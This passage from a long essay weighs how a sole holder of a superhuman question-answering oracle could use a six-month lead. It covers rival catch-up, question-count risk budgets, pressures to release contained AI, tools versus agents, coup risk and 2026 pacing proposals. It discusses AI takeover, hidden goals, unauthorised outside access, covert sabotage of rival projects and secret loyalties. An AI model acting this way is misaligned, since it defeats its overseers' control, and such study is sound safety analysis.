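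The holder's lead would therefore last longer for some kinds of question than for others. A rival might match the oracle at finding software faults in month four and at biology in month eight. The holder would benefit from asking first about the subjects in which rivals are closest to catching up.

Public benchmarks probably understate these gaps. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise public scores. One analysis on LessWrong found that the gap was almost twice as large as public benchmarks showed, which would turn four months into nearly eight.

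A sudden advance could also change the pattern. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. AISI warns that its figure of four to seven months does not predict how soon open-weight models will repeat those jumps. The same caution applies to an oracle far more capable than any person, which would presumably be a bigger jump than either.

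### Leads that outsiders cannot see

All these figures compare models that outsiders can test, and Epoch notes that leading companies do not always release their best ones. OpenAI's 722 mathematical manuscripts, for example, came from a model it had not released. A company that wanted to be the only one with an oracle would also have good reason to keep it private.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 participants gave a clear view of what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep such models internal, and only 20% expected a public release. One participant thought companies would keep the large model and sell cheaper ones trained to imitate it. An index of public models would then measure the imitations instead of the large model. Participants also saw pressures toward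 disclosure or release, including the need for revenue, leaks by employees and a habit of boasting.

Release dates can understate a company's lead or even suggest the wrong leader. Suppose company A finishes a model on 1 January and releases it on 1 May, and company B releases an equally good one seven weeks later. Judging by release dates, A led by seven weeks. If B released its model as soon as it was ready, A was actually ahead for more than five months. But if B finished its model in December and kept it for its own staff until release, B was ahead.

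Secrecy affects the holder too, because its rivals may have unreleased models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that the capabilities of the most advanced unreleased models may be especially hard to assess. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that a company using its best systems to speed up its own research determines when later products will arrive, and no outsider can examine those choices. A holder might wrongly believe it had the only oracle. This would be dangerous with a counterfactual oracle, which is safe to read only if nobody else is publishing similar predictions.

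The holder also would not know when the lead was going to end. In an invented example, leads last six months on average, but rivals are equally likely to catch up in any week, however long the lead has already lasted. A plan that needs the full six months then has about a 37% chance of finishing in time, while one that needs two months has about a 72% chance. The risk of theft would lower these chances further. If there is a 3% chance each month that somebody steals the oracle, the chance of a theft within six months is about 17%. The holder should therefore start with work that would still be useful if the lead ended the next day, and only later take on plans that are worthless unless finished.

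### Plans for a developer with a short lead

Several writers have asked what a careful developer should do with a lead of a few months. Their plans are more often for agents than for question-answering AIs, but the time is just as short.

Magma, the fictional company in Holden Karnofsky's 2022 scenario, has a lead of six months to two years. If Magma uses its system, the system may have the wrong goals and take over, but if Magma holds back, a less careful company may cause the same disaster a little later. Karnofsky suggests using the system to improve computer security, do alignment research, help governments agree on rules and enforce them, and advise Magma on its own situation. Each success could give Magma time to build a better system that is still safe, which could then help it gain more time.

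Two commentators on the scenario observed that the leading company may not have the safest system, partly because alignment may depend on luck. In their example, one firm has a 10% chance of producing a well-aligned AI and another has a 4% chance. If the first firm runs a test that aligned systems always pass and misaligned ones pass 20% of the time, its system has a 72% chance of failing. After a failure, the firm knows that its system is misaligned and should prefer to let the second firm go ahead. An actor whose oracle looks suspicious might likewise have to give up its lead, which would be much easier if it had already made an agreement with its rivals.

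Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, sorts plans by how much the people in charge are willing to sacrifice for safety. In Plan A, governments cooperate to slow AI down. Plan B relies on strong support from the American government and might include sabotaging foreign projects. Plan C depends on a responsible company that is one to 12 months ahead of its competitors and willing to use much of that lead for safety work. In Plan D, a company keeps developing AI and its safety staff do what they can. The sole holder of an oracle is in roughly the position Plan C assumes.

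Greenblatt and a colleague have drafted a roadmap for Plan C. The leading company prepares until AI has tripled the speed of AI research, then continues development under tighter controls while using its systems for safety work. It stops making them more capable once they could automate both AI research and safety research. It uses most of its lead for this pause, when it tries to make the systems trustworthy enough to manage what comes next. It then hands the decisions over to them, keeping part of the lead so that the systems do not have to hurry. The two researchers think a takeover by misaligned AI may still be the most likely outcome under this plan.

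They put the pause late because better systems get more research done each month. A six-month pause yields 18 months of safety research if AI makes the work three times as fast, and five years if it makes it ten times as fast. But people have to understand the research before they can rely on it, and the roadmap predicts that human understanding will become the limit soon after the pause begins. With an oracle, it is the limit from the first day, because nothing happens until somebody has read the answer. The holder would gain little by waiting for a more capable oracle unless its answers were also easier to check.

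A more basic difference is that Plan C ends by handing control to AI agents, whereas people choose an oracle in order to stay in control themselves. The roadmap also mentions an alternative that would suit an oracle, in which the company stops making its systems more capable, devotes all its resources to safety, lets a competitor overtake it and passes on what it has learned. Greenblatt and his colleague doubt that any chief executive would agree to this, and note that the competitor might not use the results well.

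Some writers plan for even less time. *What's the short timeline plan?* argues that there are too few detailed public plans for a world in which AI can replace the best researchers by 2027, and calls for one that would work for a company willing to accept a delay of at most three months. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project writes detailed scenarios of the future, thinks alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months (80,000 Hours podcast interview, summarised in Rodriguez and Cox 2026). His team instead recommends Plan A, the scenario in *AI 2040*, in which American and Chinese intervention delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Six months is about a twentieth of the delay his team recommends.

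Most of these plans would also fail if any one step failed. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* counts eight conditions in a safety plan that Google published in 2025. If each condition independently had a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all eight held would be only 43%. The post recommends adding routes that do not depend on the same conditions. An actor with an oracle might pursue alignment research, software repairs and a method for verifying treaties.

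A short lead limits how far the holder can follow this advice, since more routes mean fewer people on each. If one route has a 20% chance of success with everyone working on it, splitting the staff among three independent routes is better only if each has more than about a 7% chance. That seems likely for work in which the first few people contribute most of the progress, such as exploring a new idea, and unlikely for work that only a large team can finish.

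### How many questions the holder can afford

Magma's two risks correspond to terms in the formula given at the beginning, where R is the risk without the oracle, R′ the risk after success, s the chance of success and q the chance that using the oracle causes the catastrophe. If a failed plan leaves the risk at R, rearranging the formula shows that using the oracle helps only when

q < s(R − R′) / (1 − R + s(R − R′))

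As an illustration with invented figures, if R is 20%, R′ is 10% and s is 30%, the top of the fraction is 3% and the bottom is 83%, so q has to be below about 3.6%. If each question has an independent 0.01% risk of catastrophe, 300 questions give a total risk of 3.0%, which is acceptable, but 500 give 4.9%, which is too high. The limit is about 368 questions, or two a day for six months.

This is far fewer than the 1,000 quick questions a day that would give a counterfactual oracle enough practice. At that rate, the holder would ask 180,000 questions over the lead, so the risk per question would have to be below about one in five million. The holder could get the risk that low only if people never read most of the answers and a simple program scored them.

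Beyond the limit, using the oracle is no longer worthwhile, but the best number of questions is lower, because later questions usually add less than earlier ones. In the next example, the chance of success is s = 40% × (1 − e^(−n/200)), where n is the number of questions. This chance rises towards 40% as the holder asks more, and the other figures stay the same.

| Questions | Chance of success | Risk from using the oracle | Total existential risk |
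|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 20.0% |
| 100 | 15.7% | 1.0% | 19.2% |
| 180 | 23.7% | 1.8% | 19.1% |
| 300 | 31.1% | 3.0% | 19.3% |
| 500 | 36.7% | 4.9% | 20.4% |

The total risk is lowest at about 180 questions, or one a day. Beyond about 430, it is higher than if the holder had never switched the oracle on. A project under pressure would find this limit hard to accept, since its chance of success is still rising at that point. Even stopping at 180 questions lowers the total risk by less than one percentage point, so a small error in any of the estimates could eliminate the benefit.

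All of this assumes that each question carries its own separate risk. The risk may instead come from a single fact about the oracle, such as a hidden goal that it will act on at the first opportunity. If there is a 3% chance of this, asking one question is about as dangerous as asking 500. The holder should then either ask nothing or ask as many questions as it can check the answers to. A real oracle could carry both kinds of risk, and the holder would not know how much of each.

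Pessimists will accept more danger than optimists. If R is 50% and R′ is 25%, with the same 30% chance of success, the limit on q rises from 3.6% to 13%. A holder who wants to use the oracle therefore has a motive to believe the world is in great danger without it. The holder should ask someone with no stake in the project to estimate R.

### Work that outlasts the lead

Staff can read, prove theorems and write programs within six months, but much of what would lower the risk also requires people outside the project to change what they do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI coding assistants took one to four years to come into wide use among programmers, even though they were among the easiest new products to adopt. Medical AI systems that match doctors in research settings often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and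 physician training. Experts disagree about whether these delays will shrink, according to the report.

Even software repairs would reach most users only after the lead ends. If the holder publishes a repair at the end of the second month and users install it at a steady rate over two years, only about a sixth of them will have it by the end of the sixth month.

Ambitious technology takes longer still. The previous section described a plan to run fast copies of fifty researchers' brains. Greenblatt guesses, with very low confidence, that copying a human brain this way would take three to five years even with powerful AI systems doing much of the work, and might cost trillions of dollars. He considers it almost hopeless for a company with the lead that Plan C assumes. An oracle might find a faster method, but people would still have to build the scanners.

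Legislation is also slow. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024. A government could act faster if it were frightened enough, but someone would have to convince it of the danger, and the most persuasive evidence might be the oracle itself, which the holder wants to keep secret.

Treaties take years if the parties disagree about the main points, but the last stage can be quick. American, British and Soviet negotiators began talks on a nuclear test ban in 1958 and made little progress for years, largely because they could not agree on inspections. In July 1963 they dropped underground tests, the hardest kind to detect, from the proposal. They then completed a treaty in less than two weeks, and it came into force that October. An oracle that solved a verification problem might help in a similar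 way if governments had done most of the negotiating before the lead began.

Within six months, the holder has to get each project to the point where being ahead no longer matters, but doesn't have to finish it. Once a vaccine factory has a design, money and permits, construction can continue after a rival has a similar oracle. A temporary agreement to stop training larger systems could cover the years it takes to put a permanent law in place. But if a plan requires the oracle to solve new problems at every stage, it will still depend on the oracle in the seventh month, when others have oracles too.

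### What has to be true when the lead ends

A delay is worth little unless somebody uses the time to make things safer. In the example at the beginning, five holders with a monthly risk of 1% each had about a 16% chance of all getting through three years safely. If the three years start six months later and nothing else changes, the chance is still about 16%. If the first holder's work cuts the monthly risk to 0.1%, the chance rises to about 84%. By the end of the lead, something must have lowered either the danger from each new system or the number of people able to build one.

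Greenblatt's roadmap describes four ways this could happen. The leading project might find a way to align very capable systems and share it with everyone. It might stay so far ahead that nobody catches up. Regulation might hold the competitors back, or the leader might stop them by sabotage.

An oracle could help with the first and third of these without acting on the world itself, but other developers would adopt a shared method only if it were cheap enough. An actor using only an oracle would be unlikely to stay ahead indefinitely, because rivals will be running agents that work day and night. Sabotage would be a pivotal act, with the difficulties already described.

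Regulation has to be very strict to work for long. The researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that the effective computing power behind AI, which counts better methods as well as more machines, grows at least fourfold a year. A group that breaks the rules with a sixteenth of the leaders' resources can therefore match the leaders' present systems within two years. To gain ten years, a government would have to keep rule-breakers to about a millionth of the leaders' resources. A less strict rule can still be worthwhile, but it provides only a fixed delay, and somebody has to find a more lasting solution in that time.

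Defences must keep up with the systems they are meant to stop. Karnofsky wanted Magma's safe systems, plus the people and resources behind them, to be at least as powerful as any unsafe ones. A holder that stops improving its oracle so it can use it safely will not meet this condition for long. If it starts 8 points ahead on Epoch's scale and its rivals gain 1.3 points a month, they draw level after about six months and are about 8 points ahead after a year. By then the holder would need defences that do not depend on having the best AI, such as repaired software, better air filters or inspectors in data centres. One proponent of handing decisions over to AIs wanted more than three years to pass after the handover before competition forced anyone to build far more capable systems. A six-month lead is too short for this, so the holder would have to get the rest of the time by agreement or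 by force.

A counterfactual oracle also stops being safe to read once a rival publishes its own predictions. Nobody will announce when this happens, so the holder should stop reading the oracle's forecasts early. If the holder's plan still needs new answers by then, it will have to either give up the plan or rely on an oracle that no longer meets its safety conditions.

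## What the holder and its rivals do with such a system

A holder whose lead is running out could also turn the oracle into an agent. Staff could connect it to a network and let it carry out its own advice, which would save the time they had spent reading and checking that advice. None of the designs described so far can prevent this, because the holder owns the machine. So even an oracle that never manipulates anyone is safe only while its owners keep it as an oracle and do not ask it for something terrible.

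### Why people release a contained AI

In the January 2018 exchange, Kaj Sotala said that other people would have reasons to let their AI systems out of containment. His *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* sets out four such reasons, and his *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* adds crime and terrorism. He was thinking mainly of a second group that builds its own AI after a careful group has contained the first. A sole holder has no such rivals for six months, but the same reasons could lead its own staff to let the system out.

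| Reason for release | What it looks like | Effect of a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Profit and competition | A company puts an AI in charge because its competitors might | Weak at first, stronger as rivals catch up |
| Crime or terrorism | Somebody wants the power or the damage that a free AI could bring | Little change, since one thief or insider is enough |
| Ethical conviction | A designer comes to see the AI as a child with a right to act freely | Little change |
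| Confidence in its safety | Researchers think the system is too weak to be dangerous, or that it shares human values | Grows with every good answer |
| Desperation | A dying person, or the losing side in a war, prefers a small chance of rescue to none | Grows if the holder expects a rival to end the world |

As an example of the profit motive, Sotala cites automated trading, where firms trust programs with enormous sums even though a software fault cost Knight Capital $440 million in 2012. He expects established companies to hesitate before putting an AI in charge because they have a lot to lose, but he expects start-ups to try it in the hope of overtaking them. A sole holder starts with the established company's reason for caution, but by the fifth month, when it expects to lose its lead, it has the same reasons as a start-up to take the risk.

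The holder's confidence in the system is hard to guard against because it comes from the system's success. Hundreds of answers without a visible fault are not evidence of how the system would behave with a network connection, although people who have relied on it for months may feel that they are.

Some of the other reasons could lead to a release even if they persuaded only one employee. Suppose any one of 20 employees could release the oracle, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of wanting to within six months. The chance that at least one does is about 9.5%. If a release takes two people, the chance falls below 0.5%. A two-person rule is much less useful against something that affects everybody at once, such as news that a rival will have its own system in a month.

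Sotala also describes an AI that stays confined but still ends up in control. People may lack the time, knowledge or confidence to question its advice, especially once it has a record of being right. He cites Bostrom and Yudkowsky's observation that officials often follow procedures to the letter to avoid blame, and following a machine's recommendations would protect them even better. In one of his scenarios, Google starts making strategic decisions on the advice of such a system. The advice has made the company more powerful, so managers keep following it even as it becomes more questionable. Code that they do not fully understand quietly sabotages other companies' AI projects.

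This scenario doesn't require any employee to break a rule or release the AI from containment. The holder of an oracle is especially exposed to it, because the holder built the machine to get advice and act on it.

### Whether agents will always win

Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outperform tools so consistently that competition will keep the world from relying on tools for long. A tool here is an AI that only computes things for people, so an oracle is one kind of tool. Holden Karnofsky had defended tools with the example of Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it. He described a tool as calculating which action would best achieve some purpose and then summarising the calculation for the user. An agent can differ only in the last step, where it carries out the action instead.

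Gwern first argues that the better an oracle gets, the more its owner could speed up a project by removing the person who acts on its answers. Suppose the oracle takes an hour to work out each step, and the person takes another hour to read the answer and act on it. Removing the person would make the project twice as fast. If a better oracle needs only six minutes, a step takes 66 minutes with the person and six without, so removing the person would make the project 11 times as fast.

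People may also stop improving on the system's answers. In "advanced chess", where a person plays with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later players mostly picked among moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, even slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. The comparison is slightly unfair to the holder of an oracle, because a chess player knows that the program is designed to win, while the holder keeps people in the loop because it does not know what goal the oracle is pursuing.

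The second argument is that agents also think better. A system that can act can choose which examples to learn from, how long to work on each question and which experiment to run next. Gwern's example is AlphaGo, the Go program that first learned to predict human moves and then became superhuman by playing against itself. He also gives a short proof that an agent should do at least as well as any tool, given enough data to learn when actions help, because it can always choose to only answer.

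Much of this applies to oracles too, since the definition restricts only what the machine does to the outside world. AlphaGo played its games inside a computer, and an oracle could do the same or decide for itself how long to think. But it cannot run a laboratory experiment and learn from the result, so it falls behind most in subjects where nobody can predict such results well. The freedom to act internally also brings back the danger, which Bostrom raises in a passage Gwern quotes, that a powerful search for answers turns into a search for computing power.

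A commercial tool can become an agent without anyone deciding to release an agent. YouTube's recommendation system used to predict which video a person would watch next. Its engineers then switched to a method that rewards the system for the later effects of its recommendations, and one of them called the result the service's largest single improvement in two years. He said the system could now lead users "toward a different state" instead of showing them what they already knew. It still only displayed a list of videos. A holder that adjusted its oracle according to how useful staff found the answers could accidentally make the same change, which would undo the protection that the counterfactual design and Bengio's predictor depend on.

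### The case for stopping at oracles

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thought that Gwern's argument about competition supported the opposite conclusion. In *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* (2019), he assumes that somebody has built a safe and capable oracle, and gives five reasons why competition from agents would not make that achievement pointless.

He first describes how the oracle's owners can make up for its weakness. They can ask it how to build a stronger oracle, make the changes themselves and repeat the process, or they can ask it how to build a safe agent.

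The main argument is that any restriction that makes an AI safer probably reduces its performance, so a safe agent will also face competition from less safe ones. For example, a project that limits its agent's side effects will lose to one that does not. People will therefore have to coordinate on a limit at some point, and Byrnes sees no reason to wait until they have agents.

He gives two more reasons why the agreement would be easier at the oracle stage. Turning a safe agent into an unrestricted one might only require deleting the part that asks for permission, whereas turning an oracle into an unrestricted agent should take more work. Inspectors could also check the simple rule that "AGIs are not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen" much more easily than they could decide whether an agent's side effects were small enough. His last reason is that better AI may soon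 make all present thinking about AI obsolete, so nobody needs a permanent plan. He says he hates this argument and considers it a cop-out, but sees some truth in it.

Commenters on the post objected to the rule for several reasons. One said that putting pixels on a screen also changes the brain of whoever reads them. Byrnes answered that he had assumed a non-manipulative oracle. Another thought that an unrestricted agent would essentially always surpass a human with an oracle, so any period of oracles would be temporary.

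A more practical objection was that a ban on general AI would be hard to enforce. If a government or company has gained a lot from upgrading its AI every year and is told that the next upgrade would produce a general AI and is therefore illegal, it will argue that the system is still narrow, particularly if a competitor is about to make the same upgrade. Byrnes had wanted to leave narrow systems alone and admitted that he was not sure where to draw the line. He accepted that his comparison would not matter if both kinds of agreement were impossible. Somebody else proposed controlling access to computer chips, which only a few factories make, but noted that a stockpile of unused hardware could lead to a sudden jump in ability later.

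In 2022 Byrnes added a note to the post saying it has some errors and is "certainly not reflective of my current thinking". He did not list the errors there, so the note is a reason to judge each argument separately rather than a retraction of any particular one.

### What companies have built since 2025

Companies' choices since 2025 support Gwern's view on the economic question. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models went in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The systems that do this work are agents, which edit files, run programs, read the error messages and try again. The alignment experiments described earlier also used agents, and even Bengio now plans to build one around his predictor.

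These developments also weaken Byrnes's argument about the technical barrier. Writing the program that turns an ordinary language model into an agent takes little work compared with training the model. The barrier might be higher for an oracle of a different design, and Byrnes said that its height would depend on how people built the oracle and controlled access to it.

His main claim is untested, because no government has tried to forbid general-purpose agents. Trying would be harder now than in 2019, because a ban would take away products that companies already sell and use in their own research, rather than stop them from building something new. But laboratories' own AI systems accessed outside computers without authorisation in 2026, which gives governments a better reason to want a simple rule than they had when he wrote.

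For the sole holder, the dispute is mainly about what happens after the lead ends. During the six months, no rival agent is as capable as the oracle, so the holder can be slow without losing its lead. Once rivals have equally capable agents, people who insist on reading every answer will fall behind in most kinds of work. The holder is therefore under pressure to give its oracle tools before the six months are over.

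### What the holder could do with the power

Even if the holder resists this pressure, an oracle that answers every question honestly will also do so when the holder asks how to win an election by fraud or disable a neighbouring country's radar. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, an early paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, mentions only briefly that owners could use oracles in selfish or destructive ways, because it focuses on how dangerous the oracle itself is.

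In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls a working oracle "a source of immense power" for its operator. He says that this power might be illegitimate or might not serve the common good, and that using it could be extremely dangerous for the operator as well. A great deal therefore depends on who decides which questions to ask, in what order, and who sees the answers. *Superintelligence 15*, a set of notes for a reading group on the book, reports his view that the safest type of AI is less obvious than it seems, partly because some types depend on a single human. An oracle is less likely than an agent to cause harm on its own, but its owner may be just as able to misuse it.

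The formula from the beginning counts a permanent tyranny as a catastrophe, so the chance that the holder creates one adds to the total risk. In the earlier example, a pivotal plan reduced the total risk from 20% to 16.7%, and the risk remaining after success was 5%. If a successful holder also has a 10% chance of making itself a permanent dictator, the remaining risk rises to 14.5% and the total to about 19.8%. This removes nearly all of the plan's benefit, even though the oracle works as well as before.

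In 2025 the research organisation Forethought published a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power. People who attempt a coup have always needed soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. The report describes three ways AI could remove the protection this gives. Leaders could replace those people with AI systems that obey only them. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that others believe to be neutral. Or a few people could have exclusive access to abilities that a coup needs, such as superhuman planning or hacking.

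A sole holder has the third of these by definition. It does not necessarily have an obedient workforce, because an oracle cannot arrest anybody or operate a drone. The holder would need people to carry out the plan, and they could refuse, unless the holder first asked the oracle how to build an army of agents. Keeping the system as an oracle therefore gives some protection against its holder as well as against the machine. Secret loyalty would look different in an oracle. For example, somebody could train it to leave a certain official's crimes out of its answers, and other readers would have no reason to notice.

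An owner who uses the AI to seize power also increases the danger from the AI itself, because they have to trust it with a great deal and cannot easily ask other people to watch it. If the AI has goals of its own, the attempted coup may give it an opportunity to pursue them that a cautious owner would not.

Forethought recommends safeguards against each route. It says developers should adopt rules that forbid their systems from helping with a coup, have outsiders check the systems for hidden loyalties, and share powerful abilities with several independent bodies. It says governments should protect any single centralised AI project against misuse by its leaders, and avoid having one unless other risks make it necessary. This last recommendation conflicts with the six-month plan, which assumes that one actor has the only system.

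Bostrom suggests building the oracle to refuse to answer whenever it predicts consequences that meet some rough definition of a catastrophe. A participant in the reading group had much the same idea. He feared that an ambitious and aggressive man would end up in charge of the oracle, and thought this was a reason to let it refuse a genocidal command, even though a completely passive oracle had seemed safer.

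Such an oracle has to consider how people will use its answers, which Armstrong's counterfactual oracle cannot do. The scaffold around Bengio's predictor can, by applying its list of harms, but the holder controls that list. If the holder is the danger, someone else has to control the list and be able to tell whether the holder has switched off the scaffold.

### A responsible holder or a race

The usual reply is that somebody will build such a system anyway, and the world is better off if a careful group does it first. Amodei takes a version of this position. He says the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of those who build AI, and that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

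Amodei also believes that a careful company improves the others. He calls this a "race to the top" and gives an example from recruitment. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence in order to set this example, so it encourages others to race to do both. He likes the effect on recruitment but thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low. He also notes Amodei's admission that a company can set an example from second place, which would mean that setting an example is not a reason to be first.

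An example with invented figures shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose that if nobody else competes, a careless developer will build the first very capable system, and that system will have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. A careful developer then enters the race, with a 60% chance of winning and a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins. The overall risk falls to 21%. But if its entry makes everybody hurry, and this adds ten percentage points to the risk of either system, the overall risk is 31%, slightly higher than if it had stayed out. Nobody has measured how much one company's progress hurries the others.

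The six-month plan makes hurrying more likely than ordinary competition does, because a company that wants to be the only holder, and to use the time to decide what everyone else may build, threatens its rivals' existence and not just their profits. Critch raised this objection to pivotal acts. Rivals cannot see the holder's intentions, and a ruthless group would claim to be careful just as a careful one would.

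Leaders also help the companies behind them. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Chinese laboratories can train on the outputs of American models, read about techniques that have already worked and sometimes steal secrets. The article estimates that they are six to seven months behind American laboratories, and would be 13 to 14 months behind without these advantages.

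If something similar is true of oracles, a holder that sells access or publishes its methods could lose about half of its lead. Secrecy would preserve more of the lead, but it would make outsiders more suspicious and frighten rivals, who would know less about what the holder is doing.

### Sharing the decision

In 2026, employees and heads of AI companies began to ask for ways to avoid this choice. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that automated AI research could make progress too fast for people to understand or control the resulting systems. It says every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories therefore ask the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development.

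The letter had 1,134 signatures when it came out on 28 July (Stan 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,171. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines. Schulman added that he would like laboratories to start designing mechanisms for slowing down voluntarily, before the government gets involved. In the letter, the signatories ask only for the ability to slow down and do not say when anyone should use it, which probably helped attract people who disagree about that.

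A week later, in *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) defined the idea as moderating when developers in a given country, or worldwide, build AIs above a specified level of capability. They thought American rules might have to come before an international agreement. Such rules would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy.

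In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the companies would coordinate the pace of progress, and countries would then cooperate. He committed Anthropic to the first step whatever others did, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reported that China called the companies' campaign a "Cold War tactic".

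Evaluators embedded in every leading company could tell the holder of an oracle whether a rival had a similar unreleased system. The holder cannot find this out alone, and it determines whether a counterfactual oracle is safe to read. The evaluators could also tell rivals what the holder was asking. To do this, they would need to see the record of questions as well as the model, and be free to report their findings to someone outside the company.

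At the end of September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A holder that meant to misuse its oracle could ignore or leave the accord, though an honest holder might still use an auditor's report as evidence of its good intentions.

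The American and Chinese governments have their own talks, and at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 they agreed to a new round on AI safety (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Former American officials told Chow that the talks would also give Washington valuable information about China's progress and weaknesses. In September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune 2026, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*).

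Before Trump's third meeting of the year with Xi Jinping, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides would continue their AI dialogue in Shenzhen. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists four modest aims for it: preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and setting up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. Such a channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident with an oracle for an attack, but neither government would learn through it that the other had an oracle unless the other chose to say so.

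### Where the shared plans stood in late 2026

By the end of November, the furthest anyone had gone in practice was a delay by one company. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of a second essay by Amodei, reports that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Meanwhile, Google had released four new frontier models since mid-October.

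Anthropic also waits 14 days before using each new model that advances the frontier for research on later models, though it may use the model for safety work immediately. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. That would take up a third to a half of an oracle's six-month lead. If the law exempted safety work, as Anthropic's rule does, the holder could ask about alignment from the first day and would only have to delay questions about building a stronger oracle.

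Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects to the plan because Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects large companies to write the rules to suit themselves. His first objection is Bostrom's worry applied to a regulator, since a government that can stop every AI project except its own is nearly a sole holder.

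Lifland thinks the plan does too little. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. That is far longer than America's lead over China, so it would require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would continue the research as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

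ChinaTalk's estimates fall between these positions. If American companies held back each new model for six months, Chinese companies would also go about six months without new models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink America's lead but probably not eliminate it. A country could therefore slow down alone for a while, though not for the years that Lifland wants. This reasoning holds only if the followers still need the leader's models.

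Joint control of a single oracle by several parties would fit the technical requirements well, because a counterfactual oracle has to be the only one but can have more than one owner. None of these arrangements provides for that. Byrnes's rule would help, because inspectors from each party could check that a machine has a screen and no network connection. A member of the reading group on Bostrom's book compared such control to a nuclear weapon that several people have to launch together. He doubted that the people sharing control could trust each other, and expected a clever AI to set them against one another.

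Joint control would also be slow. If each of three parties can veto questions and independently objects to 30% of the useful ones, only about a third of the useful questions get through. The parties would presumably agree most easily on questions that favour none of them, such as how to design an air filter or verify a treaty. They would have the most trouble agreeing to ask how to stop other AI projects, since some of those projects would be their own.
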